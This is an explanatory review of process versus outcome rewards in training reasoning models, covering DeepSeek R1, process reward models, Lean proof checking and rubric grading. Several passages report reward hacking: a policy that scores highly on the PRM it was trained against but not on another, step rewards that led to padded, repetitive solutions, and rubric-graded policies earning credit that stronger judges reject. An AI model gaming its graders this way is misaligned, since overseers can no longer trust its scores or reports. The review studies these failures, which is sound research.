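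DeepSeek's researchers concluded that process reward models (PRMs) are good at ranking finished solutions and helping to guide a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning these advantages were limited compared with the extra computation. They published no numerical results from their PRM trials and no ablation comparing runs that differ only in whether the policy receives step rewards. They also did not describe the PRM, the source of its labels, or how much computation it added.

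DeepSeek's researchers also said the failure did not imply that such methods cannot produce effective reasoning models. Their account is good evidence that a capable team found step rewards not worth the effort in early 2025. It doesn't measure the alignment tax, or even establish that a policy trained with step rewards would have been less accurate.

The researchers' second failed attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in the Go program AlphaGo that explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to estimate which are promising. They divided answers into parts, searched for good combinations, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. Search helped at test time with a value model trained in advance, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the policy. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Like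 a PRM, the method also depended on a learned model to score unfinished answers, and an accurate one proved hard to train.

### The price of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one chain of thought. It also performed poorly on writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added several stages to fix these problems.

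It began with a few thousand readable examples. The researchers took R1-Zero's attempts that had reached the right answer, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more attempts in the same style, and people checked the results. After training the base model to imitate these examples, DeepSeek applied RL with an additional reward for language consistency:

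language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

Part of the reward was the fraction of words in the chain of thought that were in the question's language, which the training program added to the rest of the reward. The fraction was 1 for a chain of thought entirely in that language and 0.9 for one with a tenth of its words in another language.

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward, but without it the chains of thought mixed languages more and more as training went on. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same in both runs, while accuracy in programming was slightly lower with the reward. The researchers accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

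This ablation is a rare direct measurement of how much performance a model loses when it is trained to reason legibly, but it is imprecise because the plots in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* don't give exact values. The scale for language consistency runs only from 86% to 100%, which suggests that even the model trained without the reward kept most of its words in one language. The reward therefore reduced performance slightly for a fairly small improvement in consistency.

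The language reward is also the easiest kind of feedback on reasoning to provide, because a program can count words without a judge or labels. But reasoning can be entirely in English and still be wrong or too convoluted to follow. Rewarding steps that a person has understood and approved would constrain the policy much more, and this result doesn't show how much that would reduce performance.

The scores at each stage of R1's development show the same trade-off less precisely. Besides AIME, the table includes CNMO, a Chinese olympiad; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

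| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating readable examples | After RL with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The model that had only imitated readable examples was far behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. Later training closed the gap on AIME, but the final R1 remained nine points behind R1-Zero on CNMO and four behind on GPQA Diamond. It was well ahead in programming. R1 and R1-Zero differed in their training data and in several stages unrelated to readability, so these gaps don't measure how much making reasoning readable reduces performance. The reduction could still be larger than the ablation found, at least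 on some hard problems.

DeepSeek stopped judging whether each reasoning step was correct, but in training the final R1 it still rewarded how the reasoning was written and whether it was safe. Besides the language reward, the last training stage used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. They applied the harmlessness model to the whole response, including the chain of thought.

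### Evidence from outside DeepSeek

Other developers were training reasoning models with RL at about the same time. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that OpenAI's o1 pioneered the approach in 2024 and that Kimi k1.5, another high-performing model, also used it to improve its reasoning. RL can reward steps as well as final answers, so the use of RL alone doesn't show what these developers rewarded. DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs are therefore not evidence of what its competitors decided.

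The claim that answer-only training works has better outside support. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed the *Nature* paper. He told the journal's reporter Elizabeth Gibney that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 made it fairly clear that pure RL can produce very high performance (Scientific American republished her article). Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have inspired almost all the RL work on language models in 2025 up to that September. This influence also affects the evidence. When most teams start from the same answer-only recipe and improve it, step rewards fall behind partly because fewer people work on them.

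For smaller models, DeepSeek found that imitating a stronger model's output was cheaper than RL and worked better. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model performed on par with QwQ-32B-Preview, an existing reasoning model of the same size. A Qwen model of that size trained to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help did significantly better on every benchmark in the comparison. Under Uesato and colleagues' definition, imitating complete solutions counts as process-based training. But DeepSeek had selected the reasoning examples mainly for their correct answers, so a model trained on them indirectly gets much of the benefit of answer-only RL, along with any unsound reasoning habits that the answer check missed.

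## Whether outcome rewards are inherently harder to learn from

DeepSeek's models learned long chains of reasoning from final answers alone, but this doesn't show that they learned efficiently. A single reward at the end of a long solution doesn't show which steps earned it, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. If a solution runs to 200 lines and goes wrong in line 150, GRPO discourages all 200 lines equally, including the 149 correct ones before the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this problem as the drawback of outcome rewards, which are otherwise easy to scale up.

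Averaging over many attempts solves part of the problem. Suppose attempts that start the baker's problem correctly succeed 60% of the time, and the others 10%. The correct first line then earns more reward on average, although no single attempt shows why. Whether this works on long tasks depends on how fast the number of attempts needed grows with the length of the solution. If it grew exponentially, answer-only training would fail on those tasks, and developers would have a strong commercial reason to supervise steps. If it grows slowly, they can pay for more attempts instead.

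### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the number need not grow exponentially. They consider a fixed set of *n* attempts, each *H* steps long, produced by an earlier policy. Each step has a true reward that depends only on the current situation (the state) and the action taken. The data include the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

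Their method splits the outcome data in half. On the first half, it finds the reward function whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and hands the result to any algorithm designed for step rewards. For any new policy, the fitted rewards misjudge its average total by at most a constant times

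*H*<sup>3/2</sup> √(*C* log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

where |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and *C* measures coverage.

Coverage is how well the old attempts represent what the new policy does. *C* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the old one did. For example, a task might have ten steps with a choice of left or right at each, where the state is just the step number. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always goes left, the new policy goes left twice as often at each step, so *C* is 2. The old policy went left ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio for whole attempts is 1,024, and with 100 steps it would be about 10<sup>30</sup>. Jia and colleagues showed that coverage of single steps is enough for learning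 from totals, which had seemed to require coverage of whole attempts.

The fitted function could overrate early steps and underrate later ones yet still match every total in the old data, because the errors cancel, as they do in the baker's solution. It could then misjudge a new policy that combines the steps differently, but the proof shows why this can't do much harm.

Suppose attempts can enter a certain state by route A or B and leave it by route C or D, and the old policy used all four combinations. If the fitted reward is 0.1 too high on A, 0.1 too low on C and correct on B, the total is right for A–C but 0.1 too low for B–C, so the fitted reward matches the data badly. With A 0.1 too high, it can match all the data only if B is also 0.1 too high and C and D are both 0.1 too low. Every combination then has the right total, including any that a new policy might prefer, so the errors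 are harmless.

This works because what happens after a state depends only on the state, not the route into it (the Markov property). For states the old policy visited often, the data ensure that the error is nearly the same on every route in, and on every route out. The old policy visited some states too rarely for that, but the new policy visits them at most *C* times as often as the old policy did, so they add little. The proof applies this argument one step at a time, which raises the squared error by a factor of about *H*³*C* rather than by a factor that multiplies at every step.

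### What a polynomial factor can hide

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no more difficult statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The horizon, *H*, is the number of steps. For a fixed accuracy, their bound on the data needed grows with *H*³, which is a factor of 1,000 for a ten-step solution and a billion for a thousand-step one. If each token counts as a step, the factor is more than 200 billion for a chain of thought of 6,100 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics examples.

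These are upper limits for the worst case, and Jia and colleagues leave reducing them to further research. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, which suggests that the real factor is usually far smaller. Still, the theorem rules out only an exponential increase in the data needed. Under the theorem, outcome supervision could still need a hundred or a thousand times as much data as process supervision, which could easily decide which method a developer uses.

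The theorem also applies less well to language models than its simple statement suggests. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two different attempts never reach the same state. Covering steps then means covering whole attempts, as Jia and colleagues note when they discuss training on tokens, and *C* can be astronomically large. This weakens the guarantees for process supervision too, because they depend on the same *C*. In practice, many different texts leave the same work to be done. Whether a solution reaches 48 rolls by multiplying or by adding 12 four times, the rest of the problem is the same. A network that treats the two texts alike can pool what it learns from them, though the theorem doesn't establish how much this helps.

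The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome, so that both kinds of feedback describe the same goal at different levels of detail. The safety case for process supervision rests on situations where this assumption fails. An overseer who marks down "4 × 12 = 46" even when the final answer is right wants correct steps, and no amount of feedback on final answers alone would teach a policy to provide them. The theorem therefore concerns how hard it is to learn to get right answers, not to reason in ways people approve of.

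### Progress as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also asked which step rewards preserve the original goal. A step's advantage is how much it changes the expected final reward, given some policy that will finish the solution. In a mathematics problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer, this is the change in the chance of success, which Setlur and colleagues had used as a measure of progress. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy, good or bad, can serve as a process reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest final reward.

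The reason is simple arithmetic. In this invented example, the finishing policy has a 0.5 chance of success before either solution begins.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a right answer | 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.7 | +0.5 |
| Ends in a wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |

The changes always add up to the final reward minus the starting chance. The starting chance is the same for every solution to a problem, so rewarding the changes favours the same solutions as rewarding the answer. Rewarding the chances themselves can favour the wrong solutions, as the third column shows. Jia and colleagues constructed a task in which the policy that maximises summed chances falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. The same problem could affect soft labels like those *Math-Shepherd* introduced,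 because they estimate the chances rather than the changes in them.

Accurate progress rewards therefore cannot change which policy is best, only how quickly training approaches it or whether training reaches it at all. Estimated progress rewards can still mislead, and the possible loss from a given estimation error grows with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap that experiments find between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the training algorithms, not from an inherent lack of information in outcomes.

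### Adding step rewards to the answer check

Several teams have since added step rewards back to RL and compared the results with answer-only training. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which derives a reward for every token from final answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, May 2026) used a process reward model only on problems where every attempt had failed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) applied a similar rule with a reward model that allows for mistakes the policy later repairs. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) replaced the answer check entirely in some runs. The table gives average accuracy after RL.

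| Experiment | Policy (parameters) | Tests | Answer reward only | With step rewards | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 7 billion | seven, in mathematics and programming | 36.9% | 41.0% | updating a reward model throughout training |
| VeriGate | 1.5 billion | six, in mathematics | 24.8% | 27.8% | a 7-billion-parameter PRM |
| VeriGate | 7 billion | six, in mathematics | 42.0% | 43.6% | a 7-billion-parameter PRM |
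| Reasoning state propagation | 4 billion | six, in mathematics | 63.0% | 65.4% | a 4-billion-parameter PRM, trained partly on human step labels |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | 0.5 billion | GSM8K | 53.8% | 63.7% | a written solution to every training problem |

PRIME resembles the method in the theorem because it fits a total for each attempt and then uses the individual terms of that total. Its reward model, taken from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, is a language model that scores an attempt by summing β log(π<sub>φ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the tokens. Here π<sub>φ</sub> is the probability the reward model assigns to the token, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from a reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises the sum for attempts with right answers and lowers it for the rest. Each token's term becomes its reward, which the policy receives in addition to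 the answer reward.

No one labels any steps in PRIME, so the gain can't come from extra information about them. The gain supports the suggestion that ordinary answer-only RL leaves some of the information in outcomes unused. Because no one labels the steps, PRIME also offers little of the safety benefit of process supervision.

The answer check has already graded every attempt, so the training program can update PRIME's reward model on each new batch without further labelling. These updates proved essential. When Cui and colleagues kept a reward model fixed, it became steadily worse at telling right attempts from wrong ones as the policy changed, while updated reward models improved. A reward model trained in advance on 500,000 additional examples did worse than one that started as a copy of the policy, perhaps because other models had written those examples.

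Updating and running the reward model lengthened each training step from about 531 to 680 seconds, or 28%. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it took about half the time overall. But the size of the gain depended on the RL algorithm. The 4.1-point gain in the table came with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. With GRPO, PRIME raised the average only from 36.1% to 37.8%, and results fell on two of the seven tests.

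### When every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang address a different weakness of answer-only training: a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. With a 1% chance of success and eight attempts, that happens 92% of the time. In their experiments, before training, every attempt failed on 46% of MATH problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 42% for the 7-billion-parameter model. After one pass through the data, these shares were still 40% and 39%.

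This is also where the theorem helps least, because a policy that never acts as a good policy would provides no coverage. A PRM trained on other models' solutions adds information from outside the policy. VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged whenever at least one attempt succeeds. If all attempts fail, it sums the PRM's scores from each step onward and compares these sums within the group, so a habit that raises every sum by the same amount is not rewarded.

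VeriGate helped most on the problems it was designed for. Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model on only the 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed on every attempt after one pass of GRPO. Further GRPO on these problems gave 20.0% on MATH-500, and VeriGate gave 35.0%. But GRPO alone on all the problems did better than either, at 39.8%.

VeriGate's step rewards helped when added to outcome supervision, but using the PRM everywhere made the smaller model worse. When the researchers removed the rule that puts the answer check first, average accuracy fell to 21.7%, below plain GRPO. When they multiplied the step scores into one reward for the whole solution and dropped the answer check, it fell to 10.0%. On hard problems, a policy trained in this second way earned an average score of 0.51 from the PRM that rewarded it but 0.03 from a different PRM. VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and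 0.14, respectively.

VeriGate's reported gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model are averages of relative improvements, which small tests can inflate. The average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10.0%, equivalent to solving one more problem out of 30. With the smaller model, a corrected version of GRPO without step rewards averaged 26.6%, achieving more than half of VeriGate's gain over GRPO.

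The PRM must score every failed group, and it has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller policy it helps train. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how much time this adds. A developer could instead use the computation for more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts all fail 53% of the time, and 256 attempts all fail only 8% of the time. This is practical for problems that the policy sometimes solves, but of little use for those it almost never solves.

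### Allowing for repaired mistakes

Gan, Zhou and colleagues kept VeriGate's rule of using the PRM only when all attempts fail, but replaced the PRM with one that can give credit for self-correction. It estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks sound reasoning, and β, that it repairs faulty reasoning. If *p* is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

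*p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)β

Suppose a solution to the baker's problem opens with 4 × 12 = 46, and the PRM gives that line a break probability of 0.95. The probability that the reasoning is sound then drops from 1 to 0.05. If the next line corrects the product to 48, with a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of a new break, the probability of sound reasoning rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.91.

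The final probability depends on every step before it, so a label on the final answer also trains the estimates for earlier steps. This lets Gan and colleagues combine a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. RL with rewards from the PRM beat plain GRPO only when the PRM was trained on both kinds of label. Average accuracy was 63.0% with plain GRPO, 59.8% with a PRM trained on step labels alone, 61.6% with one trained on outcome labels alone, and 65.4% with one trained on both.

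Most other PRMs tested under the same rule either reduced accuracy relative to GRPO or made almost no difference. With a standard PRM trained on the human labels, the policy's accuracy was 59.0%, slightly worse than before RL. So the quality of the step rewards mattered more than having them. The new PRM's advantage is also less secure than its average makes it look, because all of it comes from AIME, the hardest test, where accuracy rose from 23.3% with GRPO to 38.9%. Across the other five tests, GRPO averaged 70.9% and the new method 70.7%. If step rewards help mainly when every attempt fails, we would expect a gain only on the hardest test. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so chance could account for part of the gain.

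### A ten-point gain with worse reasoning

The largest gain in the table is also the hardest to interpret. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO. For the process reward, a program compared the calculations in each attempt with those in GSM8K's written solutions. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for attempts more than 1.5 times as long as the written solution. This reward needs no learned judge and hardly any computation, but it needs a reference solution to every problem and penalises valid methods that the reference doesn't use.

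The process reward used more than 7,000 written solutions, while the outcome reward used only their final answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more frequent feedback. A natural comparison would be a model trained to imitate the same solutions, as DeepMind did in 2022, but the study doesn't include one.

According to the abstract, process rewards also gave more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length, but the paper's results table contradicts this. On 45 questions chosen to span three levels of difficulty, the reasoning was valid in 22% of the process-only model's solutions (about 10) and 40% of the outcome-only model's (18). The process-only model's solutions also differed more from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average against 3.6, and a smaller share of its steps matched the reference (64% against 77%).

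The sample is small, but the results are consistent across measures. The process-only model wrote long solutions that repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. Rewarding steps whose numbers matched a reference may have encouraged this, since repeating a correct calculation could raise the share of matching steps. A mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward did much better on reasoning, with 60% of solutions valid, and lost less than three points of accuracy. A step reward improves reasoning only if it measures the quality of the reasoning, and matching numbers to a reference does not measure that.

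### Faster learning or a higher final level

A lead after a fixed amount of training can mean that one method learns faster, reaches a higher final score, or both. Only PRIME provides much evidence on this. Its lead over answer-only training was 4.1 points after 240 steps, and in a longer run it was still 3.7 points after 800. With 16 attempts per problem instead of 4, the lead was 4.4 points. The answer-only policy did not catch up quickly, so PRIME's advantage was more than a short head start.

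But 800 steps is a small fraction of the 10,400 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the other experiments ran for no more than about 900. If step rewards only speed up training, they still have commercial value, because a developer who halves training time pays for half the computation. Answer-only training would not necessarily produce a weaker model, though, and a company with enough computing power could do without step rewards.

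None of these comparisons used a policy with more than 7 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues also applied PRIME to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Within 16 training steps, the model surpassed Qwen's own instruction-trained version on mathematics, but it stopped improving after about 50 steps, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. The researchers reported no answer-only run at this size, so the experiment doesn't show whether step rewards helped. R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, kept improving for far longer on answer and format rewards alone.

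In early 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models depended mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and had not yet shown meaningful progress with denser ones. *Beyond Pipelines*, an October 2025 survey, calls outcome rewards a mainstream approach for mathematics and programming, where a clear standard of correctness avoids the subjectivity of judging steps. VeriGate's gain fell by almost half from its smaller model to its larger one. This might mean that stronger policies need less help, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two sizes with somewhat different training settings. Developers can also move stronger models on to harder problems, where groups in which every attempt fails become common again. On DAPO-MATH, a harder training set than MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 79% of the problems before training and on 78% after one pass.

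## Proofs and other work without a checkable final answer

Almost every experiment so far relied on a stored answer to check the model's. Ought predicted that process supervision would matter most where no such check exists. Written proofs are the best-studied task of this kind, and since 2025 several teams have trained models to write proofs by having another model grade the argument. Developers now use similar training in medicine and science, where the results are much less convincing.

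### Why answer checks fail for proofs

A problem that asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes already states its conclusion. Any attempt can end with that statement, so checking the ending can't distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one. Some competition problems do have a final answer, such as a largest possible value, but the solver must also prove that no larger value works, and a solver could guess the value without proving this.

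A model can be much better at finding answers than at proving them. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started from P1, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. P1 found the right answer to 69% of the olympiad problems in AnswerBench, but scored 6% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, where graders mark the whole proof. The two sets contain different problems, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

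Models trained on final answers also judge proofs poorly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. DeepSeek therefore had to train a grader before it could train a prover.

### How DeepSeek trained its grader

DeepSeek published this work in November 2025, ten months after R1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, most of which asked for proofs, and had a DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

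The researchers then used RL to train a grader, called the verifier, to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave *s* and the verifier predicted *s*′, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, as long as its report followed the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gave a proof a 0 could receive full reward even if it had invented the flaw it reported. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate. Because the verifier was trained to raise this rating, the reports may have improved less than the increase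 suggests.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek automated most of the labeling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports giving the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

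The cost of such retraining was one of DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs in January 2025. For proofs, it accepted that cost.

### Rewarding the prover for admitting mistakes

When DeepSeek asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, the prover tended to declare its work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

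The verifier supplies the proof score. The assessment score is a measure of how closely the prover's own score matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the written assessment. The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming that rating is always 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
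| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover gets no reward for bluffing about a fatal flaw, some reward for admitting it, and far more for repairing it. This gives the prover an incentive to find and fix mistakes before it finishes.

The resulting model achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. It also reached gold level on China's 2024 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

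The scores required a lot of computation at test time. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then wrote 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Shao and colleagues compare their model with other companies' systems but give no results for the same model trained only on final answers. The competition scores show that a model trained on judged proofs can reach the top level, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of its ability came from the judging.

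### One score for a whole argument

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as process supervision. Li and colleagues, who used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a grader, call its score a process-level reward. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller prover on grades for whole proofs, and they call those grades outcome rewards.

Qu and colleagues are right under a strict definition. The verifier checks every step but gives the whole proof a single score, so GRPO rewards or penalizes sound and faulty steps alike. In OpenAI's 2023 study, whole-solution labels of this kind worked better than labels based only on the final answer, but not as well as step labels.

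Grading a proof as a whole gives no separate feedback on each step, but it removes much of the incentive to reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning, which is the important concern for safety. A competent proof grader wouldn't give full marks to a solution in which two errors cancel, as a check of the final answer would.

The verifier grades only the proof in the model's final response, not the much longer reasoning that the model may go through first. A written proof is both the process a reader wants to inspect and the product the developer wants to sell, but grading it is closer to evaluating a finished product than to supervising the model's reasoning.

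### Answer rewards followed by proof rewards

Li and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by training P1 in three stages and testing it after each one. They first trained it to imitate about 338,000 examples, many of them solutions, checks and repairs written by a DeepSeek model. They then used RL that rewarded correct final answers, followed by RL that used DeepSeekMath-V2's pass-or-fail verdict on the full solution as the reward.

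| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After answer rewards | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After proof rewards | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

Rewarding correct final answers improved proofs considerably, even though nobody graded the proofs during that stage. This fits the argument by Wen and colleagues that rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning when sound reasoning is more likely to produce them. Rewarding proofs then added 13 points on the hardest proofs without making final answers worse.

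Besides changing the reward, the last stage added problems without checkable answers, had the model repair its own failed proofs, and replayed rare successes. Li and colleagues did not run a control that continued answer-only training for the same time, and the advanced set has only 30 problems. Proof grading is a plausible cause of the gain, but the other changes could account for part of it.

The grader, DeepSeekMath-V2, took a lot of compute to run. It has 685 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the model it was grading. Li and colleagues describe this reward as more vulnerable to flaws in the grader, so they replaced malformed or highly repetitive responses with a fallback answer before grading.

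Qu and colleagues made grading cheaper by having Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. Each scheme listed partial credit, common fatal errors and deductions on a scale from 0 to 7. Given these schemes, a 20-billion-parameter model graded almost as well as a 120-billion-parameter one, so they used the smaller model during RL. Their 4-billion-parameter prover scored 40% on the full IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could reason for up to two million tokens per problem. The prover was first trained to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so its low cost depends partly on someone else having paid to develop that larger model.

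Giving a grader a marking scheme does not make it reliable. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its grader, ProofGrader, overscored at least 10% of solutions by more than a point and underscored about 12% by more than a point. It tended to overrate proofs that mirrored the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated vocabulary without checking that the method applied. These errors may cancel in an average score, but RL would favour the habits that earn undeserved credit.

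### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof assistants avoid this problem. In Lean, the one most AI researchers use, a person or model writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A small trusted program called the kernel then checks the complete logical argument and rejects it if there is a gap, whereas a language model can accept a flawed proof because it is worded persuasively.

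Even a single pass-or-fail reward from Lean has some of the value of process supervision, because a proof passes only if every step is valid. Most systems use Lean to give this kind of reward. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), for example, rewards or penalises a proof only after Lean has checked all of it.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's formal prover, receives a reward of −1 for each tactic. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that this encourages short proofs. The reward arrives at every step, but it doesn't measure the step's quality because it is the same for every tactic.

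Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tested whether using Lean's checks of individual tactics would help training. Every tactic in a proof that passed scored 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones scored −0.1. The training program subtracted the group's pass rate from these scores and added the result to the usual GRPO reward at the start of each tactic. The step feedback added almost no computation because Lean was already checking the proofs.

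They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers and tested each on two benchmarks, allowing 32 or 64 attempts per problem. Adding tactic rewards to pass-or-fail rewards improved results by 0 to 1.4 percentage points across the eight comparisons. Using only tactic rewards was usually worse than combining the two.

Knowing which step failed contributed little even to this gain. In a failed proof, the penalties for sound and faulty tactics differed by only 0.05. When Kim and Yun made the penalties equal, which removed the information about where the error was, results with the first prover changed by a point or less in either direction. A larger difference might have helped more, but the experiment provides no evidence that accurate, nearly free step labels would greatly improve formal proving.

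Formal checking also takes computing time and human work. AlphaProof's main RL stage used about 1.9 million chip-hours on Google's TPUs, 13 times the processor hours DeepSeek used to make R1 from its base model, though the chips differ. Because people had formalised few problems, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about a million written problems into 80 million formal ones. At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days of further training for each of the three it solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they reached a silver-medal score.

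*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

Lean can check only what someone can state in its language. AlphaProof did not cover olympiad geometry because Lean's library lacked much of what the subject needs. Hubert and colleagues also expect difficulty with research that has to invent new concepts. Medical advice and government policy have no formal version. Even when a question can be formalized, the formal statement can differ from what its author meant to ask, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of it.

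The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 add little evidence about training. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) attributes a broad range of new results to an internal frontier model and provides Lean formalisations. The formalisations let others confirm that the proofs are correct, but no one can tell from a formal proof whether the model that wrote it was trained on step rewards, whole-proof grades or final answers.

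### Rubrics in medicine and science

Outside mathematics, developers increasingly reward models using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good response. A rubric for a medical question might give points for naming a likely diagnosis and for saying when to seek urgent care. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking a final answer as a rubric with a single criterion.

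Most rubrics grade the whole response rather than each step, but they are relevant here because they reward a model for work that looks good to a reader when no measured result is available.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and others used the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses but had no influence on training.

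At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

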